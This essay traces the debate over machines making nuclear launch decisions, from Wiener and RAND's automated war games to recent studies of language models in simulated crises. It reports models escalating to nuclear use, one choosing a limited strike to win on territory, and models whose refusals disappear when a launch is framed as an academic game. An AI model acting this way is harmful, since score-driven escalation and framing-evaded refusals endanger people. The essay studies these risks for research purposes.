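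Samuel did accept Wiener's 1952 opinion that the machine's dangers were "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Wiener still largely held this view in 1964, when he told U.S. News & World Report that if people turned out to be less intelligent than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination by the machine. Both men blamed people for anything that went wrong, but a false alarm would do the same damage whether the programmer or the computer was blamed.

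Samuel's 1981 comments do not mention nuclear weapons, though he wrote them nine months after a faulty chip had put imaginary missiles on the Strategic Air Command's screens. Officers corrected that mistake within minutes, as Samuel might have pointed out, but they could do so because nobody had given a computer the launch decision. The good record of ordinary computers in offices and laboratories by 1981 was not evidence about a machine that makes that decision, and nobody is known to have built one.

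### Fail-safe devices

By 1964 many people hoped to avoid accidental nuclear war with "fail-safe" devices, which are meant to ensure that anything that breaks does so harmlessly. Wiener gave the example that it is often much better for a failing pump to empty itself of water than to explode under pressure. He approved of this method against a particular danger that people understood, but thought it of very little use against one that nobody had recognised. He concluded that fail-safe devices might be necessary but were not a sufficient precaution.

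NORAD took such a precaution when it changed the format of its test messages after June 1980. The engineers knew what to change because they had seen the fault, which the designers of the original messages had not foreseen.

A fail-safe device operates when a machine malfunctions. A launch machine built to maximize the wrong score could sacrifice its own country for points while working exactly as designed, so nothing would set the device off.

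Wiener was perhaps too pessimistic about simple precautions. If no missile can leave until two people turn keys, the keys guard against every kind of mistaken launch order, whether it comes from a faulty chip, a test tape or a badly chosen score. The designers need to foresee only that a mistaken order is possible, not what might cause it. The protection then depends on whether the two people know enough to refuse.

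It is also not obvious which way of failing is safe for a nuclear deterrent, whereas a pump's owner and neighbours all prefer a leak to an explosion. If a broken launch machine does nothing, it cannot start a war by accident, but an enemy might try to break it before attacking. Somebody who wanted certain retaliation, which the doomsday machine was meant to guarantee, would want the machine to fire when it lost contact with its owners. Engineers can build either kind of machine, but not one that fails safely by both standards.

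### Somebody else's decision

Wiener suspected that some officials would like a launch machine because it would spare them the blame. People facing a terrible decision, he wrote, often try to place the responsibility on chance, on their superiors, or on a mechanical device they do not fully understand but suppose to be objective. His examples were shipwrecked sailors drawing lots to decide whom to eat first, a firing squad receiving some blank cartridges among the live ones, and Adolf Eichmann's defence at his trial. He predicted that the official who pushed the button in "the next (and last) atomic war" would ease his conscience in the same way.

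He admitted that this motive was hard to establish in any particular case, and he did not identify an official who had it. The blank cartridges are still a useful comparison, because they let each soldier believe that he may not have killed anyone, even though the execution is just as deadly. A launch machine could do the same for everyone involved, since the programmer only wrote a rule, the general only supplied the war games and the president only agreed to install it.

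David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, made a similar argument in Science, and Burck summarised it for Fortune's readers. They thought computers encouraged people to escape responsibility, because a computer gives a neat, consistent answer without hesitation or emotion. In their example, a computer chooses a new highway's route from physical measurements, and the planners may then forget to ask whether the road will be ugly. They also worried that military systems would react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge anything.

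Burck thought these warnings valid but one-sided. He wrote that they came from "supposition and extrapolation" and that they assumed people would take the worst possible course. Some computer experts complained that Johnson and Kobler must think computer owners vastly stupid. Burck pointed out that most computers belonged to businesses, and a company that left its judgement to a machine would soon lose to smarter competitors.

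This answer is reasonable for businesses, because a company can lose money for a year, discover that the computer was the reason, and change its methods. But a government that relied too much on a launch machine might not discover its mistake until the machine launched. Burck did not claim that competition would protect governments, and he said military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

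Ulric Neisser, a psychologist interviewed for the same article, agreed with Samuel that nothing comes out of a computer that people did not put in, but drew a conclusion closer to Wiener's. A computer could be relied on only in situations its programmer had anticipated, while people expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing even in unexpected ones. He thought this defect did not matter in technical work, where success is fairly simple to define, but was extremely important in military and moral decisions. On this view, the computer's dependence on its programmer is a reason to keep it away from the nuclear button.

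### An adviser instead of a trigger

Wiener himself proposed a machine that would advise a government on the results of pushing the button and, above all, on when not to push it. This fits the policy he recommended in *God and Golem*, that people and computers should each do the work they do well. The machine would also help with the problem he had compared to ataxia by giving the person at the switch more information.

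Wiener had worked on something similar for the human body, in a group developing artificial hands that the wearer controls with electrical signals from the muscles left in the forearm. Such a hand cannot feel, so he suggested putting pressure gauges in its fingers and connecting them to vibrators on the skin of the stump. The wearer could then learn to use the vibrations as a sense of touch.

A machine that only gives advice is safer than one that launches by itself only if people sometimes reject the advice. Suppose the machine wrongly recommends launching in 1 in 100 false alarms, and a person who checks the recommendation catches nine out of ten such mistakes. If somebody always checks, 1 in 1,000 false alarms leads to a launch. If people accept the advice without checking half the time, the figure rises to 5.5 in 1,000. If they never check, it is 10 in 1,000, the same as for a machine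 that launches by itself.

In general, if *e* is the chance of wrong advice, *c* the chance that a check catches it, and *d* the share of occasions on which people accept the advice unchecked, the chance of a mistaken launch in a false alarm is

*e*[1 − *c*(1 − *d*)].

The formula also shows that even a conscientious officer provides little protection without independent information. If he can check the machine's advice only against the machine's own screen, *c* is close to zero and the risk returns to about *e*, however rarely he defers. Requiring human approval for every launch therefore does not guarantee a lower risk.

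Wiener expected people to defer too much. He told U.S. News & World Report that people used computers intelligently in only about 10 per cent of cases, and often used them "to buy intelligence that isn't there." That figure was his impression, and he cited no survey. How far people defer also depends on their orders. The Strategic Air Command's old rule for alerting the bomber crews set *d* to 1 for that step, whatever the controller privately thought. The instructions that replaced it in 1980 both lowered *d* and raised *c*.

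Wiener sensibly preferred advice on when not to push the button. Following a mistaken recommendation to launch starts a war, whereas following a mistaken recommendation to wait may mean losing weapons to a real attack, which is serious but matters less to a country whose remaining forces can still retaliate. However, an enemy who knew about the machine might try to feed it information that would make it recommend waiting. Officers might also come to take the absence of a warning as permission to launch, unless the machine always displayed what it had checked and what it could not check.

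The other half of the proposal, showing what would happen if the button were pushed, is much harder. Advice to wait can rest on simpler facts, such as a radar that shows no missiles after a warning of 200, but the forecasts would have to rely on the same war games and guesses that a launch machine would use. People could at least argue with the forecasts before acting on them.

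## What have machines done when they played nuclear war games?

Researchers have let machines play the leaders in nuclear war games since the early 1980s, though no public record describes a launch machine of the kind Wiener feared. RAND's programs of that decade followed rules that analysts had written. More recent players are language models, which learn from text, and in one widely reported study nuclear weapons featured in 95 per cent of their games. Neither kind learned by playing a war game repeatedly to win, so the results are only indirect evidence about Wiener's prediction.

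### RAND's automated superpowers

In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was worried about how analysts assessed strategy. War games with people were rich in political detail, but analysts couldn't rerun one exactly with a single assumption changed. Computer models were repeatable but left out most of the politics. RAND tried to combine the two. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) described a system in which decision models replaced the human teams and another model calculated the results of the fighting. A program called Red Agent played the Soviet Union, Blue Agent played the United States, and Scenario Agent played everyone else. Analysts could automate any or all of the players (Bennett and Davis, *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, 1984), although using people and machines together proved difficult.

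The Red and Blue programs were expert systems, which apply human-written rules to imitate an expert's judgement. A hypothetical rule might halt Red's advance if Blue had armed its nuclear weapons and Red already held its main objective. The programs chose among prepared war plans with branches for different circumstances. They were complicated automata and did not learn.

A run could begin with a crisis and escalate to general nuclear war or end well short of it, depending on the assumptions in the rules. A count of the runs that went nuclear would therefore reflect those assumptions more than any tendency of machines to escalate. This dependence on rules was an advantage for RAND, since an analyst who doubted a result could look for the rule that had produced it and change it. A later version let analysts compare two different leaderships for each superpower.

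### The first language models

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text by predicting what comes next. Its makers usually then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Like Samuel's checkers program, it has weights that training adjusts, but vastly more of them. Its training rewards accurate predictions, and later people's approval, rather than victory in a war.

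In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let five language models run imaginary countries. All five escalated in some way, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not reliably predict. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the most aggressive and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback. This suggests that such training restrains a model, but only one model lacked it, so the difference could have had another cause.

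Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked directly for a decision or first had the model write out a discussion among the players. These discussions contained little real exchange, and giving the players different backgrounds did not make the models play them realistically.

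### Twenty-one crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

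The two countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and a cautious young president. Beta had 347 warheads, a much larger army and an unpredictable leader. On each turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

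The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, which Payne adapted from one of Kahn's. It ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each rung had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only the descriptions in words. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs. A side won outright if it led by five points, and otherwise the side with more territory at the end won. If both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction. Civilian deaths did not count in deciding the winner.

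The table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given rung or higher. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125) | Limited nuclear use (450) | Threat against cities (850) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
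| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. No model ever chose any of the eight rungs that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. A nuclear strike seldom made the opponent back down on the next turn.

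Payne concluded that the taboo against using nuclear weapons had not restrained the models. He thought they treated limited nuclear use as an ordinary tool and stopped short only of total annihilation.

### What counted as nuclear use?

The 95 per cent figure may include games in which no nuclear weapon was fired. Payne's count of "tactical use" includes everything from 450 upwards, but the rungs at 850 and 950 are only threats. He reports three cases in which a side made such a threat without the earlier nuclear use that would have given it full weight. If these came from three different games with no other nuclear use, the number of games with a real strike would fall to 17, or 81 per cent, which is still very high.

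The university's press release added to the confusion. Its headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), uses the 95 per cent figure for signalling, while Payne's statement lower down uses it for tactical use. His paper reports that figure for tactical use and also for games in which both sides signalled.

The figure also counts games rather than individual actions. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model went to 450 or above in at most 11 per cent of its actions. An average game contained about 31 actions. If each had a one in ten chance of being nuclear, independently of the others, 96 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear action (1 − 0.9<sup>31</sup>). The figure per game matters more for a real crisis,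 since one strike could start a nuclear war.

The critic's main complaint is about accidents. When a model chose a rung at 125 or above, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving its action one to three rungs higher, and never moved it lower. These accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 and 725, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly reported the accidents as the models' own choices.

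Claude's clean record at the top of the table was partly luck. It reached 850 about ten times, and an accident of two or three rungs from there would have caused all-out war. If each of those ten choices had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and accidents of one, two and three rungs were equally likely, each choice had about a 6.7 per cent chance of causing all-out war. The chance of at least one all-out war across all ten would be about one half.

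### The effect of a deadline

Nine games had no deadline except the limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew of a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, though half of these games ended in a knockout well before it. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75 per cent of its games with a deadline. It reached 450 or above in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in every appearance with one.

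In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. This comes close to Wiener's nominal victory on points, because the model used a nuclear weapon to win under a rule that counted territory but not what the strike had destroyed.

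Payne thinks that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. He also says he could not fully separate the deadlines from the stories that came with them. In one story, intelligence reports said the enemy was about to launch, and the instructions told the model that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the nation's independence, and the model had to consider "all options". A leader who believed such instructions might escalate even without a deadline.

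### The model, the instructions or the rules?

The choice of model probably affected how far the games escalated. In a crisis about keeping allies, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities and ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same crisis against itself and never went beyond signalling. Both games had the same rules and story, but with only one game for each pairing, chance could have contributed to the difference.

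A model's answer can also depend on the language it reasons in and how the decision is described. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last turn of a contest over an imaginary resource, after nine fixed turns of steady escalation. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy the opponent and win the game with no possibility of retaliation. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game, so their refusals gave little protection against someone who described a launch as a game.

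*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites other work in which rewording a crisis, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. The benchmark repeats each question, shuffles the order of the answers and adds different framing sentences to otherwise identical situations. This should make it easier to tell a model's usual answer from an effect of the wording.

The strongest evidence that rules matter comes from League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI players act for Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided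 war again. In the third, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

This fits Wiener's argument well, because a fixed goal changed the result when extra weapons had not. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's had to pick from a list. League and Dawson don't know which difference between their games and Payne's explains why their first games stayed peaceful. They propose running one model through one crisis a few hundred times, changing only the goal and the way of choosing moves.

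Payne's rules rewarded escalation. A threat against cities scored 850 on the escalation ladder if either side had already used a nuclear weapon in that game, and only 350 otherwise. When Claude played itself, the losing side made such a threat at 850 while the other side chose a lesser one at 350, and the 500-point gap turned a losing position into a win. If neither side had used a nuclear weapon by then, both threats would have scored 350 and the losing side would have gained nothing from the move.

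These rules may also explain why no model made concessions. A model that chose a lower rung than its opponent always lost ground, and the scoring gave it nothing in return, whereas a government in a real negotiation may give something up because it expects something back. Payne, who found the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, suggested instead that training might make concessions hard for the models, or that they feared for their reputations.

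A machine designed only to maximize its territory one turn ahead would choose all-out nuclear war every time, unless it expected the opponent to do so on the same turn. Whatever the opponent did, a higher rung on the escalation ladder would gain more ground or lose less. Payne's models deliberately chose all-out war once in about 650 choices. A machine trained purely to maximize territory would probably have been much less restrained, so something in the models' training held them back even though the rules rewarded escalation.

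### Comparing the models with people

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenario". Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot support that comparison. He compared the models with the record of real leaders since 1945, who were not playing a scored game.

Older games with people are not a fair comparison either. Players in the political games that Pauly studied rarely used nuclear weapons, but referees ran those games, and nobody won by escalating further than the opponent. People playing under the fixed rules of RAND's mathematicians readily used hydrogen bombs. To find out whether language models are more aggressive than people, researchers would have to give both the same instructions and scoring.

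Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a war game without nuclear options, and the results were mixed. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but doesn't mention that the two groups agreed on about half of the actions. *AI nuclear integration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises an experiment that included nuclear options. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly behaved like the human participants, but both launched nuclear weapons more readily. This is better evidence of a real difference between models and people, though it comes from an unpublished manuscript about models that are now old. The same experiment found that people examined a computer's advice more critically after seeing it fail, which is relevant to how much protection a human check provides.

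Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes, thinks models may not understand stakes as people do. Human players don't die in a war game either, but they may still imagine the deaths, as the players at RAND seem to have done. Payne raises the possibility that the human taboo has held only because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it.

### Text in place of experience

Wiener asked what a launch machine could learn from. One partial answer, which he did not consider, is what people have written about war, including histories, strategic theory and novels. Language models, which did not exist when he asked, learn from such writing and can pick up much of the general knowledge that a checkers program lacked, such as what hunger does to a city or how often warnings turn out to be false.

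Some of this knowledge showed in the tournament. When the instructions warned of an imminent attack and urged a first strike, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. It explained that the intelligence was uncertain and that acting on it might start the war the strike was supposed to prevent. This resembles Petrov's doubt about the warning on his screen. In another game, Gemini received a similar warning and chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn.

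The models' explanations are weak evidence of why they acted. Payne had the models write their assessments before they chose, so the assessments could have influenced the choice, but that order doesn't prove that they did. In the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither model could reliably explain why it launched.

But the writing about war between two nuclear powers consists of the same conjectures that Wiener distrusted. According to League and Dawson, the analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' escalation on this material, which in their view contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Payne also points to the Cold War literature that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. If they are right, today's models may be repeating the arguments of 1950s strategists.

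A model can also repeat what it has read when the situation calls for something else. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model would have no historical war to copy in a nuclear crisis, but it might follow a familiar scenario from a book just as rigidly.

As with the simulated airfield attacks, more runs of the same model would not reveal this kind of error. League and Dawson therefore suggest testing models against historical crises, human players and mathematically optimal play. Some researchers have begun the last kind of test, comparing language models with the best policy that reinforcement learning can find. A program that learned a nuclear war game this way, by playing repeatedly for the highest score, would be much closer to the machine Wiener described than any language model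 in Payne's tournament.
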